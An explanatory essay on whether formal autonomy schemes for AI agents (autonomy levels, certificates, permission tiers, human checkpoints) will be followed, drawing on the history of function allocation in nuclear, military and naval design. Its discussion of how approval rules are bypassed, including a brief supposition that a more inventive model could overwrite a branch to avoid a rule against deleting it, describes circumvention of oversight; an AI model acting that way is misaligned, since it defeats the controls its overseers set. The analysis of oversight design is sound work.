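# Will formal autonomy schemes for AI agents be followed? The evidence from human factors and from agents in use

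## Earlier allocation methods and the schemes proposed for AI agents

Function allocation means deciding, when designing a system, which functions people perform, which machines perform, and which they share. It is part of human factors, the discipline of fitting equipment and procedures to the people who use them. Its formal methods go back to 1951, when American psychologists were asking how much machines should take over from air traffic controllers.

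The same question arises again with AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with little instruction in between. Companies and researchers now propose explicit rules for what an agent may do alone and what needs a person. Any such rule or procedure is an allocation scheme. The older methods are a discouraging precedent because designers mostly didn't use them.

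Every system has an allocation of work between people and machines, whether or not anyone used a method to reach it. *Function Allocation*, an entry in Usability BoK's reference guide for usability professionals, recommends that designers weigh error rates, fatigue, costs, hazards, technical feasibility, ethics, and whether people want to do the work. Often nobody weighs any of these, and *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983) describes how the decision is then made by default. An engineer picks a piece of equipment that needs controlling and copies the controls from the last plant, without noticing that there was a choice. Designers who do consider automation tend to automate whatever is easy, including tasks that people do better, and leave the most burdensome tasks to the crew. The hardware then fixes the allocation, and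 nobody can recover the reasons for it from the drawings.

In software, too, a developer who gives an agent a password that permits deletion has allocated deletion to the agent, even if the developer never thought about it.

### The Fitts list

The oldest and simplest allocation tool is a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. A group of psychologists under Paul Fitts drew it up in 1951, writing on the future of air navigation and traffic control. In six of the statements, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. In the other five, machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely,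 reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

Taken literally, Fitts's list implies that each function should go to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. But Fitts's group wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would later build, and they doubted that a person could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. In 1962 Fitts called the whole attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading".

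Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, gathers the main criticisms. People and machines cooperate on most functions, but a two-column list implies that each function belongs to one or the other. The right division also depends on context, which the list leaves out. If designers automate everything they can, people get whatever tasks remain. The list is also old. Kovesdi notes that specialists still treat it as a useful starting point. This may be because nothing else is as easy to understand.

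### The nuclear procedure

Pulliam and colleagues wrote their method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published it as NUREG/CR-3331. One of them, H. E. Price, had already published an allocation model for aerospace in the 1960s. They started from a flaw in the either/or comparison, which is that a machine does not necessarily do a task well just because people do it badly. For example, both are good at slowly sorting objects by size, and neither is good at weighing many competing values. Each function therefore needs separate estimates of how well a person and a machine would perform it.

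They plot the two estimates for each function as a point, with human performance on the horizontal axis and machine performance on the vertical. The region where the point falls suggests what to do with that function.

| Where the function falls | What the designers do |
|---|---|
| Both unacceptable | Redesign the function, or keep it only as a last resort |
| Machine unacceptable, person acceptable | Give it to a person |
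| Person unacceptable, machine acceptable | Automate it |
| Both acceptable, person clearly better | Give it to a person, unless something else overrides |
| Both acceptable, machine clearly better | Ordinarily automate it |
| Both acceptable, little between them | Decide on cost, workers' preferences or proven experience |

The axes have no numbers because Pulliam and colleagues thought that each estimate depended on too many variables to be scaled, and that there was hardly any reliable data on how people think at work. They also limited the plot to people and machines as components of a control system. Law, cost or the workforce's wishes can override the result.

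Around the plot they built a sequence of questions, which a small team works through for one function at a time:

1. Must a machine do this, because conditions are dangerous, the task exceeds human ability, or law or safety policy requires automation? If so, can a machine actually do it?
2. Must a person do it, because of law, a labour agreement, or the need for people to keep control of basic policy and of the on/off switch? If so, can a person actually do it?
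3. If neither is mandatory, how well would each side handle the sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding that the function involves? Is the function too broad to allocate whole, so that the team should divide it and start again?
4. Is a machine clearly preferable, or a person? If neither, should the two split the steps between them?
5. Should a person take some of the remaining work in order to stay occupied and informed?
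6. If nothing so far has forced a decision, what do cost and the designers' preference suggest?

In step 5, the team goes back over the tasks it has given to machines and checks whether operators will still know what is going on, regardless of whether a person or a machine performs each task better. Operators who only watch a plant lose the up-to-date mental picture of it that they would keep by actively running it, and they need that picture most in an emergency.

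The team's chair belongs to neither the engineering group nor the human factors group, makes the final decision, and records the reasons and any important dissent. The team should spend only a few minutes on each function, because the result is a hypothesis to be tested later. Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, call this testing the main advance on earlier procedures, which had stopped at an untested proposal. In the second phase, the designers check the provisional allocation against human limits, reliability requirements, cost, training and whether an operator would accept the resulting job. Whatever fails goes back for another round. According to Kovesdi, the nuclear industry's 2015 guidance on control rooms follows this method closely.

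### Levels of automation

Levels of automation came out of work on underwater vehicles and remotely controlled arms. By the late 1970s divers were close to the depth at which the work became too dangerous, and nobody could yet build a robot to replace them. Engineers wanted something in between, with a computer running short routines while a person planned, watched and stepped in. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels for such arrangements. In its later and more familiar form it runs roughly as follows:

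1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
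9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts on everything, and ignores the person.

The biggest step for a supervisor is from level 5, where nothing happens if they are asleep, to level 6, where the action goes ahead anyway.

A single number is still too coarse to describe most systems, because a machine may gather all the data and make none of the decisions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a function into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A radar display that ranks approaching aircraft by danger has a high level of automation for analysis and a low level for action.

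Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to use the model to choose levels of automation as well as to describe them. A designer proposes a level for each stage, then asks how it would affect people's workload, their awareness of the situation, their tendency to trust the machine too much, and their skills. Next, the designer considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The effects on people come first because automation changes what people do rather than simply taking over their tasks.

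### The schemes for agents

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and ordinary software executes, for example to read a file, run a command or send a message. The schemes proposed for agents are of three main kinds. Autonomy levels grade an agent by how independently it acts or by the role its user keeps. Permission tiers sort actions into those that are allowed, allowed after approval, or forbidden. Human checkpoints are points at which the agent must stop until a person approves.

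A human checkpoint is level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale applied to a single action, and autonomy levels are a shorter scale of the same type. Permission tiers look more like the opening questions of the nuclear procedure. A team uses those questions to identify what a machine must do and what a person must do, and then compares their performance.

### An agent told to clean up old branches

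Suppose several programmers share a code repository, which stores their software and its history. Each works on a branch, a separate line of changes that they later merge into the main version. Merged branches pile up and are mostly clutter. One programmer tells an agent to "clean up old branches".

Deleting a merged branch loses no work, because the main version already contains it. An unmerged branch that looks abandoned after eight months may still hold the half-finished work of a colleague on leave. Deleting it is irreversible unless the colleague has a copy on a laptop or the hosting service keeps deleted work for a while.

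The request contains at least five functions. Someone or something must list the branches with their dates, check which are merged, decide what counts as old, find out whether anybody still wants the unmerged ones, and delete the rest.

The Fitts list allocates the easy parts of cleaning up old branches. Listing and checking are repetitive, so they go to the machine. Deciding what counts as old, and whether anybody still cares about a branch, takes judgment, so it goes to a person. Deletion fits both categories, because it is a routine command repeated forty times and also the step that puts a judgment into effect. The list doesn't consider whether an action can be undone. It is also outdated for this kind of task, since current agents improvise, find patterns and reason from examples, abilities that in 1951 were reasons to keep a person involved.

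The nuclear procedure gets further. A team using it would see that "clean up old branches" is too broad to allocate, and would divide it much as above. It would probably treat the meaning of "old" as a matter of policy for people to settle. It would also see that the agent is bad at judging whether a colleague still wants a branch because the repository doesn't record what the colleague wants. The agent could write to the colleague and ask, which would make the function a shared one. Once the list is final, a person and an agent can both delete the branches well. Cost favours the agent, but the need to keep the programmers informed favours having a person do it, or at least read the list first.

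The plot is less useful for judging how serious a mistake would be, because its axes measure how well each side performs. Two functions can sit at the same point even though an error in one takes a single command to undo and an error in the other loses a month of work. Pulliam and colleagues knew that risk and value judgments disturb most allocations and left both to the panel's expertise, but there is no panel here. The method is also for designers who know a system's functions before they build it, while this request came from one user, in four words, after the agent was in service. Kovesdi makes a similar complaint that the guidance assumes designers are starting from scratch, while existing nuclear plants have to buy vendors' equipment that they can configure in only a few ways. A software team that buys a ready-made agent is in much the same position.

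At level 5 of the scale, the agent proposes a list of branches to delete and waits for approval. At level 6 it posts the list and deletes the branches after an hour unless someone objects. At level 7 it deletes them and then sends a report. Level 7 is sensible for merged branches, but for unmerged ones the report may come too late to be useful. Using the four stages, the team can be more exact, letting the agent gather and analyse information freely while keeping decision and action at level 5.

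The scale does not specify which level is right or what a person must see before approving. A list of forty branch names with a single "yes" button counts as level 5, whether it shows only the names or also includes the author, the date of the last change and a warning about unmerged work. The programmer has a fair chance of spotting the colleague's project only if the list includes those details.

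The new schemes have the same gaps. A permission tier can require approval for every deletion, which is easy to state but will produce many requests about harmless branches. Requiring approval only for unmerged branches is closer to what the team wants, but the command that deletes a branch from a shared repository can be identical whether or not the branch has been merged, so whoever writes the rule has to make the software check the branch as well as the command. A checkpoint guarantees that the agent will pause, but not what happens during the pause. An autonomy level assigned to the whole agent hardly helps, because in a single task the agent performs some actions that need no supervision and one that does.

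### Three kinds of bypass

Even if the team finds a good rule, such as letting the agent delete merged branches on its own but requiring it to ask before deleting others, the rule can still fail to control what happens. Such a failure is a bypass, and it takes one of three forms.

A team may fail to follow a scheme in three ways. First, it may never carry the scheme out. For example, nobody decides which deletions need approval, so the agent's default settings apply. Second, the scheme may exist only on paper. The team's policy requires approval, but the agent holds a credential that lets it delete anything. Third, people may switch the scheme off in use. After the twentieth approval request, a programmer changes the setting to stop them. Approving every request unread is a borderline case. The setting is still on, but nobody is checking the requests, so it makes sense to study this case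 alongside the third.

Each form requires different evidence. Design histories and designers' own accounts can show whether they carried out a scheme at all. Price and Pulliam looked at both for US military procurement, where the rules required function allocation, and found no case of anyone doing it systematically across a whole system. Missing records alone are weak evidence, though, because designers rarely document an allocation even when they have thought about it. Paper compliance is harder to detect because it requires comparing the document with the working system, and outsiders often see only the document, as in a nuclear licensing review. Switching off can be detected during operation from changed settings, approval rates and the time a person spends on each request.

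Evidence about one way a scheme can go unfollowed does not apply to the others. Software that blocks unapproved deletions can stop an agent whose credentials allow what the written policy forbids, but it does not help a team that never wrote a rule. The habits of designers in the 1970s are also weak evidence of how a programmer will respond to an approval prompt.

Price and Pulliam's one observation about use is that operators and pilots repeatedly defeat their automated systems to take manual control. This is good evidence that users will undo an allocation that does not suit them. It is weak support for predicting that programmers will commonly turn off approval requests, because doing so takes a person out of the loop, usually to save time, while the operators were putting themselves back into it.

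## The case for specifying an agent's autonomy in advance

Proponents of formal schemes want developers to choose deliberately how often an agent stops for human input, write that choice down and let someone else check it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes the fullest case for this.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They separate it from capability, which is how well the agent performs on tests, and from agency, which depends largely on what its tools let it do. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only use a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that can browse the web, run code and edit files but keeps asking its user what to do next.

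Feng and colleagues argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a small, well-defined job. This separation matters because if autonomy came with capability, as people often assume, developers would have nothing to specify and would simply wait to see how much the next model could do alone.

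An example illustrates this by changing only the user's role. The agent always has the same model, tools and computer, and the user always asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request, completes code | The whole plan, every decision, and whether to accept a suggestion |
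| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then does its share of the tasks while the user does the rest | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, reassign tasks, and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and research, and asks about direction and sources | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Decides at those points, and can name in advance which actions need approval |
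| 5. Observer | Produces the finished report without contact | Can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues sketched these five agents but did not build and compare them. They also don't treat a higher level as better. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and level 2 suits people who want to keep their skills. Level 4 suits jobs with many small, low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of level 5 will usually outweigh the benefits, with exceptions such as an agent sealed off from the outside world.

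The difference between levels 3 and 4 is easy to miss. If a programmer wanted old branches cleaned up, a level 3 agent would ask what counts as old. A level 4 agent would decide that itself and ask only for approval before deleting, provided that it or the programmer had classed the deletion as consequential. At both levels, Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever made the initial request. That may be another AI agent, so level 4 doesn't guarantee that a human will be asked for approval.

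### The autonomy certificate

A company that buys an agent can't see what its developer intended. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the maximum level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) and one operating environment. It would accompany the agent's identifying data so other developers and other agents could look it up.

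A third party would issue the certificate. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the AI evaluator METR, or for-profit companies. The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case". This is modeled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. An autonomy case is narrower and needs to show only that the agent behaves at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

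The certificate is useful because it sets an upper limit on the agent's autonomy. A hospital that buys an agent certified at level 3 could argue to its safety reviewers that the agent will consult someone before it acts. Developers who combine agents from several companies could also plan around the levels. A team made up only of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that they would be hard to steer or audit.

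A change to the specifications or the environment can void the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new occasions to ask for approval. Another example is moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, which creates new tasks to divide between the agent and the user. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, though it would go faster if the change was minor.

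### Reading autonomy from the code

Testing is slow, and running an unfamiliar agent can do damage. A few months before the certificate proposal, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried a check that doesn't require running the agent. They read the orchestration code, which is the ordinary software that passes the model's outputs to tools and determines when the model stops.

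They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and graded five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: what actions the agent can take, and in what environment. The other three concern oversight: how the agent's interactions are organised, whether it consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. A single line of code determines some of these attributes. For example, AutoGen's human-input setting has three values, "always", "terminate" and "never". Another setting determines whether code written by the agent runs directly on the computer or inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine.

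Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the highest autonomy grade for actions, generally because they could execute arbitrary code, and seven received the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, which is meant for agents that never consult the user. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because the framework's settings don't show the tools developers add themselves. This weakness matters because the harm an agent can do depends so much on its actions.

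Code inspection works best for checking fixed arrangements, such as whether an agent has an approval setting, runs in a container or has a limit on its number of steps. It can cover many agents cheaply, before anyone deploys them. Cihon and colleagues accept that it misses behaviour that emerges only in use, how an agent adjusts to what a user says, and the effects of outside services.

Even a simple setting can be misleading. Under "always", an AutoGen agent asks for input after every step, but if the developer has set an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay without input. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that moves it from level 5 to level 6, where the agent acts unless a person objects in time.

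Applications made of several agents are even harder to grade. Two of the ten, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that needed a person, while the sub-agents that did the work ran without one. But Dream Team got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement and GraphRAG got the lowest. The grades may differ for a reason, such as whether the person was a fallback or the main source of input, but a buyer who saw only the grades would think the two applications were opposites.

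The most encouraging result for proponents is that the developers of ten applications mostly kept the oversight arrangements AutoGen gave them, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container. The sample is small, but if most developers accept what the framework supplies, a few framework authors can specify a great deal in advance without convening a panel for each function. The result also suggests that many developers are not choosing an arrangement at all. Pulliam and colleagues described the controls in nuclear plants as similarly unchosen.

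### Singapore's checkpoint rules

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), approaches the problem through the agent's actions. IMDA published the framework in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from the responsible ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, so it is not binding law.

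IMDA tells organisations to define the points at which an agent needs human approval, and suggests four groups of actions:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or legal work, or doing anything that may create liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
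- **Actions the user has singled out**, such as purchases above a certain amount.

This list suits the branch clean-up better than the nuclear procedure's plot did, because it takes account of whether anyone can undo a mistake.

The framework also covers approval requests, which should be short and clear, state the risk, and leave out long logs and raw data. A yes or no is enough for access to a database, but a person reviewing an agent's plan may do better to edit it. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects them.

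IMDA expects some reviewers to approve too readily. Its main concerns are alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far. The January version already recommended regular audits of human oversight. The May revision added measurements of how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take. Few rejections or very quick responses may indicate rubber-stamping. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's, train reviewers in how agents commonly fail, and make sure they know the subject. If no approver is reachable, or an agent attempts something no approval policy covers, the software should refuse the action.

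Those measurements are sensible but ambiguous. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing may not be paying attention, or may have an agent that rarely makes mistakes. IMDA sets no threshold for either measurement.

It also says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so checkpoints have to be selective. One of its case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. CodeBuddy reads files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval for a shell command, a text instruction to the operating system, can last indefinitely for a given project or command, unless a later version of the command looks suspicious.

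### Four premises and their objections

The argument holds only if developers can choose and describe an agent's autonomy, outsiders can check it, and it does not change afterwards.

**Developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy.** One objection is that capability will determine the level, because pauses look more like wasted time as agents improve. Most evaluations of autonomy also still rely on tests of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks. Feng and colleagues concede that capability influences autonomy, but their argument requires only that a developer can choose among several levels for a given model, and AutoGen's human-input setting shows that this is possible.

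It is less clear who chooses the agent's level of autonomy. CodeBuddy lets each user or organisation change a project's default permissions, so Tencent's choice is provisional. A proponent can answer that a certificate specifies a maximum and customers may pick any setting below it. This works only if the product has no setting above the maximum, so the developer would have to remove an option that some customers want.

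Specifying an agent's autonomy in advance assumes that it can be described. A single level is a crude description of an agent that does dozens of different things, and some critics reject ordered levels altogether for similar reasons. A narrower problem is that at level 4 the user approves consequential actions, but somebody has to decide which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question.

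The best reply is to describe the actions as well as the agent. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, did this for its internal IT support, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before launch, it scored every type of support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

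This is function allocation, done one function at a time and before deployment by a company with a product to ship, so it is a counterexample to the idea that nobody will bother. However, the account is the company's own and appears in a document meant to collect good examples. Support tickets are also unusually easy to sort into types, unlike a request such as "clean up old branches", which doesn't come with a type.

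**Outsiders can check an agent's level.** Feng and colleagues think code inspection is a useful first step but can't show how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the tester first gives the agent a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches a pass mark, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks while approving and rejecting actions, as a level 4 user would, then adds advice, as a level 3 user would, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to pass.

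This procedure can confuse inability with restraint, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate. An agent that never asks anybody anything and is bad at its job would fail the first round, then pass once the tester starts sending it advice. It would end up at level 3, even though nothing in its design makes it consult a person. A tester could fix this by recording when the agent stops to ask, whether or not it succeeds, and by reading the code to see whether anything forces it to stop.

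It would still be hard to prove that the agent goes "no higher", because no finite set of tests covers every situation. Even a correct certificate describes only the agent, not its user. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none. In that case, the certificate's usefulness depends on whether the user pays attention when approving actions.

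Under the proposal as written, a certificate may not survive a model update. The model is part of the specifications, so a new one can void the certificate and require the developer to renew it. The same goes for new prompts and tools. If every change counts, a company that updates its agent monthly will have to renew its certificate every month. If only major changes count, somebody has to decide which changes are major, and the developer has an incentive to call its own changes minor.

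IMDA offers a workable compromise for internal reviews. Small prompt refinements may get a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy may need a full one. Companies can also reduce the number of changes that reach them. The pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents built into vendors' products to those products by default, because the vendors may not have tested what happens when their agents act on other systems.

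A stronger reply for proponents is that some parts of a certificate hold up better than others when the model changes. If the software around the model contains a fixed list of actions that need approval, the same list applies to a new model, and an issuer would mostly need to confirm that the software hasn't changed. At level 3, by contrast, the agent is supposed to judge when its user has something useful to contribute. That judgment comes from the model, so the old tests provide little evidence about the new one. Certificates would therefore last longest where the rule is simplest. Even there, a more inventive model might reach the same result through an action the list doesn't cover, such as overwriting a branch instead of deleting it.

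### Certificates and graded schemes by late 2026

No one appears to have issued an autonomy certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues describe. The closest equivalent in use is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to accounting and advisory firms, announced in May that its agents had earned AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor.

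AIUC-1 addresses some of the doubts about outside checking. According to Sensiba, another audit firm that offers the service, an accredited auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Vendors evidently agree to both. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that recognises certified companies in its public registry, says the adversarial testing happens every quarter. This limits how long a change can go unexamined, although a vendor could still replace the model the day after a test.

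AIUC-1, however, covers areas such as security, safety, reliability and data privacy, and does not set a maximum level of autonomy. It is good evidence that vendors will submit to inspection when customers ask for reassurance, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on what their agents may do alone.

Grading has spread further than certification. IMDA cites the five user roles and condenses them to four, with no separate consultant role. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, includes level 2 among its criteria for selecting systems. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* describes a risk-management profile with six levels on which organisations are to place their agents, from direct human control to a user who only observes.

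Only some of these grades have consequences. At MSD, which has its own five levels of agency, an agent's level determines how much review it gets. Agents at the lowest levels pass through quickly, and the company is building software to enforce its policies before it enables the higher levels. Accenture's *Agent Maturity* also runs from level 1 to level 5, with separate certification for performance, security and function, but it calls level 5 the highest maturity. That gives developers graded on the scale a reason to move up it, whereas Feng and colleagues wanted the level to be a limit.

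## The case that designers will skip formal allocation again

Pessimists about autonomy schemes for AI agents point to the history of function allocation after 1951. Specialists spent decades developing formal methods for dividing work between people and machines. Textbooks promoted these methods and US military rules required them, but designers mostly kept dividing the work in other ways. On this view, AI developers will agree that autonomy levels and permission rules are sensible, but will skip the work of applying them to meet release deadlines.

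Much of the evidence comes from specialists who wanted the methods to succeed, which makes their reports of failure fairly credible. But they worked on weapons, warships, factories and power stations, so applying their findings to AI agents requires a separate argument.

### Six decades of evidence

An early complaint came around 1960, when two experienced specialists, Swain and Wohl, reviewed how far to automate the equipment that engineers use to test other equipment. They concluded that there was "no adequate systematic methodology in existence for allocating functions", and thought this was probably the central problem of their field. In their view, ten years of research and practice had brought nobody closer to one than Fitts's group had come in 1951. This was an expert judgment about the available methods, and isn't evidence of how many designers had tried one.

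Some twenty years later, Price and Pulliam searched US military procurement histories and found no systematic allocation across a whole system. This is the most direct evidence that designers didn't use formal allocation. Price and Pulliam blamed the lack of a recognised method. Researchers had proposed longer lists, computer simulations and step-by-step guides, but most of these either never reached a working form or relied on large collections of reference data that didn't exist. Most methods also helped mainly with perception and movement, while running a reactor or a spacecraft largely requires thinking. Price and Pulliam's company was developing its own method at the time, so it had some reason to find fault with the others.

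From 1988 to 1991 a NATO research group reviewed the human factors techniques used in different nations. *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* (Beevis and Essens, 1997) reports that the group judged function allocation the weakest class of technique available. The techniques reportedly used in design projects were narrow and lacked detail, and those recommended in the literature had not matured in two decades. The group then held a workshop on how to improve function allocation. Participants agreed that it was clearly needed, but no new technique emerged.

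The NATO ranking is informative because it compares function allocation with other techniques from the same profession. If engineers simply ignored human factors specialists, all of the specialists' techniques should have done equally badly. Kovesdi similarly contrasts function allocation with task analysis, the detailed study of what a person must do to complete a job. Specialists use task analysis in nearly every field they work in, but public, real-world cases of function allocation are "notably limited".

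A shortage of public cases is weaker evidence than a search of project records, since companies may do formal allocation without publishing it. At least one public case has also appeared since Kovesdi's complaint. A month later, *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) reported a trial of one method for existing nuclear plants. A national laboratory ran the trial for the US Department of Energy, so it doesn't show whether a company would have done the work unprompted.

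The study most relevant to everyday practice is from 1997. Psychologists at the University of Sheffield compared the allocation methods in the literature with those that designers of naval systems used. They listed the requirements for a method suited to naval work and checked both groups of methods against the list. Neither group matched the requirements, and the two groups also differed from each other. The technique that practitioners used most widely was still the Fitts list or some variant of it. So designers still did allocation, but they used the crudest method they had instead of the more elaborate ones that came after it.

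Robert Fuld, who worked in nuclear design, argued from experience in 1993 that formal function allocation was a frustrating way to do practical design. In 2000 he called it "a useful theory but not a practical method". This is one practitioner's opinion, but he knew the method. In *The Future of Function Allocation*, Hancock and Scallen (1996) were not surprised by his 1993 criticism. They were more troubled that nobody had answered it in three years, although major textbooks still recommended the method. They wrote that if silence meant consent, the profession agreed with Fuld.

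### Why designers passed over the methods

One common explanation is that an allocation is cheapest to change at the start of a project, when designers know least about how it will turn out. Hancock and Scallen thought that designers do not know enough at any stage to describe every task in the terms that a Fitts-style comparison needs. Dearden, in *Allocation of Function in early systems design*, describes the same timing problem for the complex systems that interested BAE Systems, the defence company that sponsored the research. Years and millions of pounds may separate an allocation decision from the first chance to try it in a simulation or prototype. A team that allocates early has to fill in the method with guesses, but a team that waits for evidence may find the decision too expensive to change.

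The choice of technology often determines which tasks go to people and which to machines before anybody considers it. This happens when an engineer copies the last plant's controls or when someone buys a vendor's ready-made system. Designers who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people have no use for a formal method either.

Formal allocation also takes a lot of work. The US nuclear industry's 2015 guidance has seventeen steps. Numerical methods can take even more work for a smaller decision. To control the delay between messages that a car shows its driver, one model from 2008 estimates the driver's mental workload from their age, the car's speed and the curvature of the road. The estimate is precise, but it may not hold outside a laboratory, because many other things affect a driver on a real road.

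Designers also got little from the effort. Beevis and Essens point out that most techniques only rank people against machines on each kind of task. Engineers can't work out from a ranking how much faster, safer or cheaper a system will be, so few of these analyses could be related directly to system performance. When defending a budget, it is much easier to weigh two seconds of response time against its cost than to do the same with the statement that people have better judgment. The problem seems to have lasted, since Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation*, found that many methods published after 1983 are still qualitative and descriptive.

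These difficulties probably reinforce one another. Engineers learn from their profession's record of what worked and what failed, and Price and Pulliam noted that allocation decisions needed such a record too. If few teams use a method and fewer write about it, the next team can't tell whether it is worth the effort. Kovesdi adds that the nuclear procedure is harder to adapt to a new project without worked cases.

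All of this is plausible, but it rests on the experience of specialists. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would give some design teams better data or a shorter procedure and see whether they then allocated functions more deliberately than other teams.

### A method built for its users

The Sheffield psychologists tried to remove some of the obstacles. In the 1980s, during a project on computer-integrated manufacturing, they listed what would make an allocation method usable by designers and proposed a method based on that list. After their naval comparison they developed another, sociotechnical method, published in 2002. Its users design the technology together with the jobs and the organisation around it.

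The main change is the order of decisions. Participants first consider how to organise the work system as a whole, then divide tasks among people, and then between people and machines. Future users take part, and the criteria include teamwork and the quality of the resulting jobs. A team following this order is less likely to assign people only the leftover tasks, because it considers their jobs before automating anything.

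The psychologists tried out the method at a workshop on redesigning part of a naval command and control system. Their evaluation was preliminary and drew on the participants' opinions. Such opinions can help show whether the method is too hard to understand or use, which is a common complaint about methods, but not whether the redesigned system would perform better at sea or whether using the method is worth the effort. The participants had also set aside time for the workshop, so they weren't under the same pressure as a project team with a deadline.

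### Why the Fitts list survived

Fitts himself came to regard his list as a mistake, and researchers have criticised it ever since. In 2014, two researchers at Delft University of Technology offered an explanation for its survival. They argued that the list is a good scientific theory of allocation, whatever its faults as a design method. A theory in this sense explains or predicts designers' decisions but doesn't have to guide them.

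The Delft researchers judged the list by six criteria that psychologists use to appraise theories: plausible assumptions, a reasonable explanation, ease of interpretation, simplicity, fit with existing data, and application to new cases. The list is simple, with eleven statements and no equations, and it applies to physical and mental work in almost any industry. It also fits designers' usual practice of giving machines the data collection and routine control and leaving people to diagnose, plan and decide.

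The list's rivals lost these advantages as they became more realistic. Researchers often evaluate an allocation method by counting how many requirements it meets, which encourages them to add variables. Each variable makes the method more realistic in some respect but also harder to use, and often limits it to a narrower class of systems. Researchers had tested many of the newer models only in laboratories. Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale, wrote in 2004 that no other allocation model had replaced the list for simplicity and ease of understanding.

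A close fit between the list and real systems is no evidence that anyone consulted the list, because engineers who automate whatever machines do well will produce the pattern it predicts even if they have never heard of it. The Delft researchers can accept this, since they defend the list as a theory, but it limits what we can learn from the list's survival about getting designers to follow a scheme. The citation counts they present also measure the habits of people who write papers.

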